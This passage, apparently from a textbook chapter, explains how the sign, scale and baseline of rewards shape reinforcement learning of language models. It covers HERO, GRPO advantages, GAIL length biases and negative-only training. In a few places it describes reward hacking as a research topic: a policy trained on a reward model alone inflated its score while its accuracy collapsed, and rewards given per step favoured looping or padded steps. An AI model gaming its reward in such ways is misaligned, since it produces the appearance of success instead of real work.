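The loss is the sum of −log P over all the labels, where P is the probability of the label actually given. Training adjusts the cut-offs along with the network. To anchor the scale, the developer fixes one cut-off, such as the checker's, at 0. Only r is needed once training is over. (The *Safe RLHF* loss combines the first and third formulas, with a single cut-off at 0.)

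Suppose ratings run from 0 to 4 and the cut-offs are −3, −1, 1 and 3. A response with r = 0 has a 73% chance of a rating of at least 2 and a 27% chance of at least 3, so the chance of exactly 2 is 46%. A stricter group of annotators can have its own, higher cut-offs.

This also stops a rare positive label from making every other response look bad. In the heart-emoji data, the cut-off for hearts is about 6.9 if a typical message has r = 0. A missing heart pushes the score down with a strength of only σ(0 − 6.9) = 0.001, compared with 0.5 for a 0 from the checker. Although both labels are zeros, the model learns to treat a missing heart as very weak evidence that a response is bad.

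The cut-offs are only reliable if some responses have labels from more than one source. If one source labels only chat responses and another only mathematics, a low share of 1s could mean that the source is strict or that the responses are bad, and it's impossible to tell which from the data. The formulas also assume that the sources rank responses the same way and differ only in strictness, so they don't resolve conflicts like the one between helpfulness and harmlessness.

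### Joining a checker's verdict with a reward model's score

A developer can also leave the reward model unchanged and combine its scores with a checker's verdicts while training the policy. Reward models and checkers make different mistakes. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (Tao, Kulikov and colleagues at Meta, 2025) tested both on 750 responses to math problems whose answers are hard to check. The best rule-based checker accepted 68.4% of right answers and no wrong ones. A reward model with a cut-off score of 1 accepted 91.7% of right answers, but also 46.4% of wrong ones.

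Their method, HERO, uses the verdict to set the range of the reward and the reward model to rank responses within that range:

1. Sample several responses to a problem, then run the checker and the reward model on each.
2. Divide the responses into those that the checker accepted and those that it rejected.
3. Within each group, rescale the scores so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Call the result u.
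4. Give rejected responses the reward −α + 2αu and accepted ones 1 − β + 2βu.
5. Multiply the rewards for the problem by a weight that rises with the spread of its reward-model scores.

Suppose α and β are both 0.05, and the checker accepts two answers to 17 × 24 that score 4 and 6, so they get rewards of 0.95 and 1.05. It rejects "I am not sure", "398" and "four hundred and eight", which score −1, 1 and 5 and get rewards of −0.05, about −0.02 and 0.05. The correct answer in words now ranks first among the rejected responses but stays far below the accepted ones. As long as α + β is less than 1, every accepted response gets a higher reward than every rejected one. The rescaling also removes any constant that the reward model adds to all of a problem's scores.

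The researchers trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 2,000 problems of a single type, or on 1,000 of each type for the mixture. Before reinforcement learning, the model scored 48.2 on easy-to-check tests and 47.1 on hard-to-check ones.

| Training problems | Tests | Reward model only | Checker only | HERO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to check | Easy to check | 56.4 | 58.3 | 62.0 |
| Easy to check | Hard to check | 54.6 | 57.1 | 66.3 |
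| Hard to check | Easy to check | 55.1 | 47.4 | 56.8 |
| Hard to check | Hard to check | 53.7 | 54.2 | 56.5 |
| Mixed | Easy to check | 55.1 | 56.1 | 58.8 |
| Mixed | Hard to check | 54.0 | 58.9 | 64.1 |

The reward model's results on all four easy-to-check tests are identical for hard-to-check and mixed training, so one set may be a copying error. HERO also led in all six comparisons that used a second model, OctoThinker-8B, beating the better alternative by 2.0 to 5.6 points.

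Training on hard-to-check problems produced the smallest gains over the better alternative with Qwen, but the largest with OctoThinker. Tao and colleagues built the hard-to-check set by generating solutions and keeping problems whose solutions failed the checker. The set therefore probably includes many problems that were too difficult, as well as right answers in unusual forms, so it is not a clean test of unusual answer formats.

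The separate ranges seem to matter. A plain weighted sum of the verdict and the reward-model score reached at most 58.7 on the easy-to-check tests, barely above the checker alone. Adding raw scores can easily let a wrong answer with a high reward-model score outrank a right one. Training on the reward model alone was also unstable. On hard-to-check problems, the average score rose from below 5 to above 40 within 150 steps, while accuracy on the MATH-500 test fell from about 75% at step 50 to almost zero.

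Most of HERO's benefit appears to come from grading the rejected responses. When Tao and colleagues graded only the rejected responses and gave accepted ones a fixed reward, the average score on easy-to-check problems rose from 59.4 to 61.4, and the score on hard-to-check problems rose from 62.2 to 68.4. Using a reward model with 72 billion parameters instead of 7 billion made little difference.

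Grading matters most when the checker rejects every response to a problem. Training compares responses to the same problem, so giving them all 0 leaves the policy nothing to learn from. HERO instead gives them rewards from −α to α. If training also divides the reward differences by their standard deviation, as the standard version of this algorithm does, even a tiny α gives the reward model full influence on such problems. The same division would cancel the weight from step 5. Adding that weight raised the result on hard-to-check problems from 69.4 to 73.2, so the researchers probably either applied it after the division or left the division out.

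## How the level and sign of the reward affect the trained model

Reinforcement learning turns the score of each response into a change to the policy. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning*, another chapter of the textbook, gives the basic form of the update:

change to the policy ∝ multiplier × direction that makes the response more likely

In the simplest method, the multiplier is the reward itself. A reward of 1 makes the response more likely, −1 makes it less likely, and 0 causes no update. Sampling the wrong answer "398" therefore leaves the policy unchanged if wrong answers are labeled 0, but makes "398" less likely if they are labeled −1.

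On average, however, the two sets of labels push the policy in the same direction. Suppose a policy answers "408" 25% of the time and "398" otherwise, and the probability of "408" is σ(z), where z is the only adjustable parameter. Sampling "408" changes z by 0.75 times the reward, and sampling "398" changes it by −0.25 times the reward.

| Labels for right and wrong | Change in z after "408" | Change in z after "398" | Average change | Standard deviation |
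|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +0.75 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.32 |
| +1 and −1 | +0.75 | +0.25 | 0.38 | 0.22 |
| 2 and 1 | +1.50 | −0.25 | 0.19 | 0.76 |

The average for +1 and −1 is exactly twice the average for 1 and 0, so a developer could get the same effect by doubling the learning rate. Even labels of 2 and 1, which reward the wrong answer, give the same average as 1 and 0. In general, adding a constant c to every reward adds an average update of

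Σ π(y) × c × ∇ log π(y) = c × ∇ Σ π(y) = c × ∇1 = 0

where π(y) is the probability of response y and ∇ is the slope with respect to the policy's parameters. The probabilities always add up to 1, so their sum has no slope.

Individual updates do differ. With labels 2 and 1, drawing "398" makes it more likely, and only a large number of draws corrects this.

### Subtracting a baseline

Most methods subtract a baseline from the reward and use the difference, the advantage, as the multiplier. If the baseline is the average reward of several responses to the same prompt, adding a constant to every reward raises the baseline equally and changes nothing. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method for reasoning tasks, also divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards:

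advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of eight answers are right. With labels 1 and 0, the average is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433, so a right answer gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = +1.73 and a wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. With +1 and −1, the average is −0.5 and the standard deviation 0.866, so the advantages are again 1.5 / 0.866 = +1.73 and −0.5 / 0.866 = −0.58.

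Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) give the general formula in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*. If a share p of the answers is right, each right answer gets √((1 − p)/p) and each wrong answer gets −√(p/(1 − p)).

| Right answers out of eight | Advantage of a right answer | Advantage of a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | none in the group | 0 |
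| 1 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 7 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 0 | none in the group |

Changing the label for wrong answers from 0 to −1 does not make GRPO penalize them more. The penalty depends on the model's success rate on each problem, so mistakes on easy problems get the largest penalty.

If all eight answers are wrong, each reward equals the average and the update is zero under either set of labels. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, lists groups whose answers all pass or all fail as a cause of stalled training. Its suggested fixes include sampling until enough groups are mixed and removing prompts that are too easy or too hard.

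Zhu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *What Drives the Zero-to-One Jump?*, try to learn from all-wrong groups instead. They found that when a policy was about to solve a problem for the first time, its failed attempts had more of their uncertainty near the beginning. Their method ranks failures by this pattern and gives the largest penalties to those with the most early uncertainty, on the theory that small updates can redirect them most easily. They report that the chance of at least one right answer in 256 attempts rose by 10.0 percentage points on the 2024 AIME, a 30-problem mathematics contest, and by 6.6 points on the 2025 one, which is about three more problems solved in 2024 and two more in 2025.

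### When the offset still matters

The argument about averages covers a single update on fresh responses. Over many updates, the level of the reward can matter even when the noise is the same. *Beyond variance reduction* (2020) compared baselines equally far above and below the least noisy one, which made their updates equally noisy. With the lower baseline, which has the same effect as higher rewards, the agent tended to commit to actions it had already tried. With the higher one, it kept moving away from them. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) cites earlier work suggesting that reducing the tendency to commit may matter more than reducing noise.

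The offset also stops canceling when the responses come from another policy, such as an older version of the same model. Suppose the older version answered "408" only 10% of the time. Adding c to every reward now changes z on average by

c × (0.10 × 0.75 − 0.90 × 0.25) = −0.15c

A positive constant pulls the policy back toward the older version, and a negative one pushes it further away. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) derives this effect in general. *Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (2026) discusses a method that deliberately uses this effect by lowering the baseline, so that successes count for more and failures for less. The rationale is that the policy has little to learn from failures it might not have produced itself.

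A developer can also shift the baseline on purpose when using fresh responses. *Don't Let Gains FADE* (2026) works out the weights for labels 1 and 0 without dividing by the standard deviation. If p is the share of right answers in a group, raising the baseline by δ gives each right answer a weight of 1 − p − δ and each wrong answer a weight of −(p + δ). With δ = 0.1, every answer in an all-wrong group gets −0.1 instead of 0.

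The choice of labels also matters when a developer adds other penalties. If a developer subtracts 1.5 for bad formatting, a right but badly formatted answer gets −0.5 whether wrong answers are labeled 0 or −1. This is worse than a well-formatted wrong answer labeled 0 but better than one labeled −1, because the gap between right and wrong is twice as large with +1 and −1 as with +1 and 0.

The position of zero also matters when scores are multiplied. In *Negative Advantage Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) train search agents with a reward equal to the answer's score, between 0 and 1, multiplied by 1 if the format is correct and 0 if it isn't. If wrong answers scored −1 instead, breaking the format would raise a wrong answer's reward from −1 to 0.

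### Why the sign can decide when an agent stops

The offset matters most when an agent collects a reward at every step and training maximizes the sum. Adding c to each reward increases the sum by c times the number of steps. If every step earns 0.1, taking 20 steps over a five-step task raises the total from 0.5 to 2. If every step earns −0.1, giving up after one step yields a total of −0.1, which is higher than the −0.5 for finishing the task.

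Both biases arise because an agent receives no reward after the episode ends, which is equivalent to a reward of 0 at every later step. The agent therefore gets more total reward by continuing when rewards are always positive, and by ending the episode when they are always negative.

Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic*, showed how this affects GAIL and related methods, which reward an agent for behavior that a classifier mistakes for the expert's. Let D be the probability the classifier gives to "expert". Developers had used three formulas for the reward:

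| Reward | Sign | Bias |
|---|---|---|
| −log(1 − D) | Never negative | Toward continuing |
| log D | Never positive | Toward stopping |
| log D − log(1 − D) | Either | Toward stopping early in training, when the classifier easily recognizes the agent |

In their example, an expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another agent goes from state 1 to state 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and only then to the goal. Moving from 1 to 2 makes up half of both agents' steps, so D = 0.5 and the first formula gives 0.69. The final move makes up half of the expert's steps but a quarter of the other agent's, so D = 2/3 and the reward is 1.10. The expert never moves back, so that step earns 0. If each later reward counts 1% less than the one before it, the totals are

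expert: 0.69 + 0.99 × 1.10 = 1.78

looping agent: 0.69 + 0 + 0.98 × 0.69 + 0.97 × 1.10 = 2.44

The paper's rewards are smaller because it uses base-10 logarithms, but the looping agent still earns more reward. So even a fully trained classifier rewards the agent for taking a detour.

The bias can also make an uninformative reward look good. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the classifier's output at 0.5 for every input, which gave a simulated one-legged robot the same positive reward at every step until it fell. The reward contained no information about the expert, but the robot still reached about a third of the expert's score and did better than one trained to imitate the expert's actions directly.

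Their remedy is to learn the reward of the end state. After an episode ends, the agent stays in a marked end state, and the classifier learns whether being there is typical of the expert. Every episode now continues forever, so adding a constant to every reward, including the end state's, adds the same total whatever the agent does. On two robot-arm tasks that required finishing quickly, the agent learned quickly with this change, whereas the always-positive reward failed completely without it, even with 600 human demonstrations.

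The same bias could affect language models that are rewarded for each reasoning step or conversation turn. If each sound step scores 1 and each unsound step scores 0, a model can raise its total by adding steps that are sound but useless. Giving the whole response a single score avoids this, although a reward model can still favor length for other reasons.

### When preferences describe advantages

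Reward models trained on comparisons of short clips can cause the same problem, because the pairwise loss does not determine the level of their scores. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, argue that people usually judge a clip by how good the decisions in it were, which depends on where the clip starts and ends as well as on the reward collected in it.

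Suppose a robot loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal five steps away. One clip shows two steps toward the goal, and another shows two steps away from it. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so a model based on reward predicts that people would prefer each clip half the time. Knox and colleagues instead use the optimal advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best available one. Each step toward the goal has an optimal advantage of 0. Each step away has −2, because it wastes one step and requires another to undo it. The clips therefore total 0 and −4, and the predicted probability of preferring the first is σ(0 − (−4)) = 0.98.

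If people do judge clips this way, the reward model learns the optimal advantage. Using this as a reward is harmless when the model is exact, because the best action in every state scores 0 and every other action scores less, so no sequence of actions can total more than 0. Learning can also be faster, because each score already reflects an action's later consequences.

Comparing clips of equal length determines these scores only up to an added constant, so a learned model might give the best actions +0.1, which rewards an agent for going around in circles forever, or −0.1, which rewards it for ending the episode as soon as possible. In 1,080 simulated runs, Knox and colleagues could largely predict how this mistake would affect performance by checking whether any circular route had a positive total score.

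Their remedy resembles the one for GAIL. They let clips run past the end of an episode and set the reward there to 0. A clip that ends early then contains fewer learned scores than one that doesn't, so comparing the two gives information about the constant. In 30 small simulated worlds, the change substantially improved policies trained on the learned scores and moved the best action's score closer to 0, though some bias remained. Choosing the action with the highest score avoids the problem, since adding the same constant to every score doesn't change which is highest.

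A computer generated all the preferences in these experiments from the optimal advantage, so the experiments show what follows if people judge clips by optimal advantage, but don't test whether people do. An earlier study by some of the same researchers did find that this assumption fitted human preferences better than the usual one.

Knox and colleagues also apply their argument to chatbots. Developers usually train a chatbot to maximize the score of its next response, even though a conversation has many turns. This would be shortsighted if the score were a reward, but it makes sense if the score is an advantage, which already accounts for later turns. If a developer instead added up scores over a conversation, an arbitrary constant in the scores would again favor longer or shorter conversations.

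### Training on wrong answers alone

Right and wrong answers change the policy in different ways. To study each effect separately, Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained some policies only on right answers, with a reward of +1, and others only on wrong answers, with a reward of −1. They sampled eight answers to each of 7,500 mathematics problems. They had to turn off the usual normalization because rewards that are all −1 become 0 when the average is subtracted.

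The table shows results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k answers is right. PPO is an older method that learns its baseline with a second network.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Right answers only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
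| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 |
| Both, right answers weighted 0.1 | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on wrong answers alone nearly matched PPO and GRPO on the first attempt at MATH problems. It also kept the original model's ability to find a right answer in 256 attempts, while training on right answers alone reduced that ability. With another model, Qwen3-4B, training on right answers alone didn't help, but training on wrong answers alone did about as well as GRPO.

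The two methods give different results even though their objectives are mathematically the same. The probabilities of a right and a wrong answer add up to 1, so making wrong answers less likely is the same as making right ones more likely. The first method labels right and wrong answers 1 and 0, and the second labels them 0 and −1, which shifts every label by 1, and neither uses a baseline. The difference must come from what the averaged objective leaves out, such as the small number of samples and repeated updates on the same batch. Training on right answers reinforces the few solutions that happened to come up, at the expense of equally good ones that didn't, which is the commitment that *Beyond variance reduction* describes.

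The results have limits. On AIME, the model trained on wrong answers solved only one more problem than the GRPO model when given 256 attempts. All the models are from the Qwen family, which was already strong at mathematics before this training. Performance also declined noticeably when training on wrong answers continued for hundreds of steps, but giving right answers a small weight prevented the decline.

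### Where the freed probability goes

Pushing down a wrong answer does not identify the right one. In their analysis of a single token, Zhu, Xia and colleagues show that the scores of the other tokens rise in proportion to their current probabilities. Suppose the policy has just written "17 × 4 =", gives "58" a probability of 50%, and draws it. The correct continuation is "68". One update of size 1 has these effects:

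| | "58" (penalized) | "68" (right) | "78" (wrong) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy that favors "68" over "78": before | 50% | 40% | 10% |
| After | 40% | 50% | 11% |
| Policy that favors "78" over "68": before | 50% | 10% | 40% |
| After | 40% | 11% | 50% |

The penalty is identical in both cases, but in the second, most of the freed probability goes to another wrong answer. Training on wrong answers therefore works best when the model's next most likely answer is often right, which may be why it worked so well with Qwen. If the model later answers "78", another penalty can make that answer less likely, but a model with many wrong alternatives may need many such penalties.

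A reward for the right answer makes one token more likely and all the others less likely. *Soft Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) argues that negative updates are less stable because they make many irrelevant tokens more likely at once, and it weakens them more than positive ones as the policy changes. According to *Addressing Performance Saturation for LLM RL via Precise Entropy Curve Control* (2026), training on positive advantages mostly lowers entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its probability, while training on negative ones mostly raises it. Entropy still tends to fall with GRPO because models are more confident in their right answers.

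### Trusting only verified failures

Negative updates are especially attractive when a checker's rejections are reliable but its acceptances aren't, as with program tests that omit some cases. Xu, He and colleagues (2026) measured the reliability of several checkers in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*. Between 20% and 78% of accepted answers were wrong. Rejections by program tests and puzzle rules were always correct, and those by a language model checking its own mathematics were correct at least 95.8% of the time.

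Their method, NOPO, never rewards an accepted answer. For each rejected answer, let Δ be the logarithm of its probability now divided by its probability under the starting model. The loss is

(accepted share of the group) × (2/β) log(1 + e^(βΔ))

where β is 0.1. The second factor has a slope of 1 when the probability is unchanged, and the slope shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. It falls to one half once the answer is about 59,000 times less likely, which is only a small change per token in a long answer.

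The first factor reduces the penalty when few answers pass. If two of eight pass, each of the six failures has a weight of 0.25, and if none pass, the update is zero. Subtracting the group average without dividing by the standard deviation would initially give a wrong answer labeled 0 the same weight. NOPO therefore resembles an ordinary update with the positive terms removed.

Xu and colleagues trained two Qwen3 models on programming, logic and mathematics problems, using only the incomplete checkers, and tested them with complete ones. Averaged over five benchmarks, NOPO's pass@16 was 52.9 for the smaller model and 52.1 for the larger, compared with 48.9 and 48.3 for GRPO. On the CodeContests programming problems, the advantage depended heavily on the number of attempts:

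| Training of Qwen3-4B | Pass@1 | Pass@16 | Pass@512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.0 | 41.2 | 51.1 |
| GRPO | 37.2 | 43.8 | 48.5 |
| Right answers weighted 0.1 | 22.4 | 47.6 | 63.6 |
| NOPO | 26.9 | 50.5 | 67.0 |

GRPO is much better for a user who wants a single answer. NOPO helps when the developer can generate many answers and has a way to find the right one, but an incomplete checker may miss it.

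The main results also come from the problems the models trained on, though with stricter tests. When Xu and colleagues tested models trained with CodeContests on three other sets of programming problems, NOPO averaged 29.5, compared with 23.7 for the untrained model and 23.3 for GRPO. The method needs a checker that catches many failures. On mathematics, where the checker flagged only 9% to 13% of wrong answers, NOPO gained 0.9 points over GRPO with one model and lost 0.5 with the other.

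Removing the first factor lowered the larger model's results on all five benchmarks by 1.2 to 4.4 points. This suggests that penalizing groups in which every answer is wrong is harmful, whereas Zhu, Liu and colleagues report gains from doing so. Both findings may hold, because their method still rewards right answers on other problems, which can keep the policy stable, while NOPO rewards no answers.

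### Evidence of harm from negative updates

Wrong answers often share most of their text with right ones. The solution that ends in "398" may contain the correct step "17 × 20 = 340", and penalizing the whole solution makes that step less likely too. To measure this, Deng and colleagues applied one GRPO update to a single problem at a time and checked how the probability of its right answers changed. For some problems the probability hardly rose or fell, and it usually rose much more when they removed the negative updates. The worst cases involved wrong answers that were nearly right, or right answers in the wrong format.

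Negative updates were still useful overall, since training Qwen-Math-1.5B without them lowered its average score by 1.3%. Deng and colleagues got better results by reducing the penalty only on the tokens that most suppressed correct answers.

Shared steps cause more trouble for agents that act over several turns. Wu and colleagues found that standard GRPO training of search agents ended in garbled text and then endless repetition, after 58 of 205 training steps with Qwen2.5-7B and after 40 with a small Llama model. They estimate that 44% of the intermediate steps penalized with Qwen2.5-7B were probably correct, because those steps retrieved only documents that successful runs had also found.

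Negative advantages outweighed positive ones for almost all of training. GRPO's advantages sum to zero within each group of responses, so the imbalance probably comes from how training spreads them over tokens and steps. Wu and colleagues reduced the penalty on steps that seemed correct and scaled up the positive advantages of final answers to match the negative ones. They also stopped training the policy on a marker that begins every turn. With these changes, none of the three models collapsed, and the average score of Qwen2.5-7B rose from 49.2 to 56.7.

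Other papers support the link between negative updates and collapse but differ on which wrong answers do the most damage. *Diagnosing and Stabilizing RLVR Training through Entropy Dynamics* (2026) found that entropy rose as training collapsed, and that suppressing updates likely to raise entropy made training more stable. In *Is the Importance Ratio Necessary for Stable Reinforcement Learning in LLMs?* (2026), training collapsed if the policy kept learning from negative examples to which it already assigned a high probability. The theory in *On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) instead attributes the most damage to wrong answers to which the policy assigns a low probability, along with those that closely resemble right ones.
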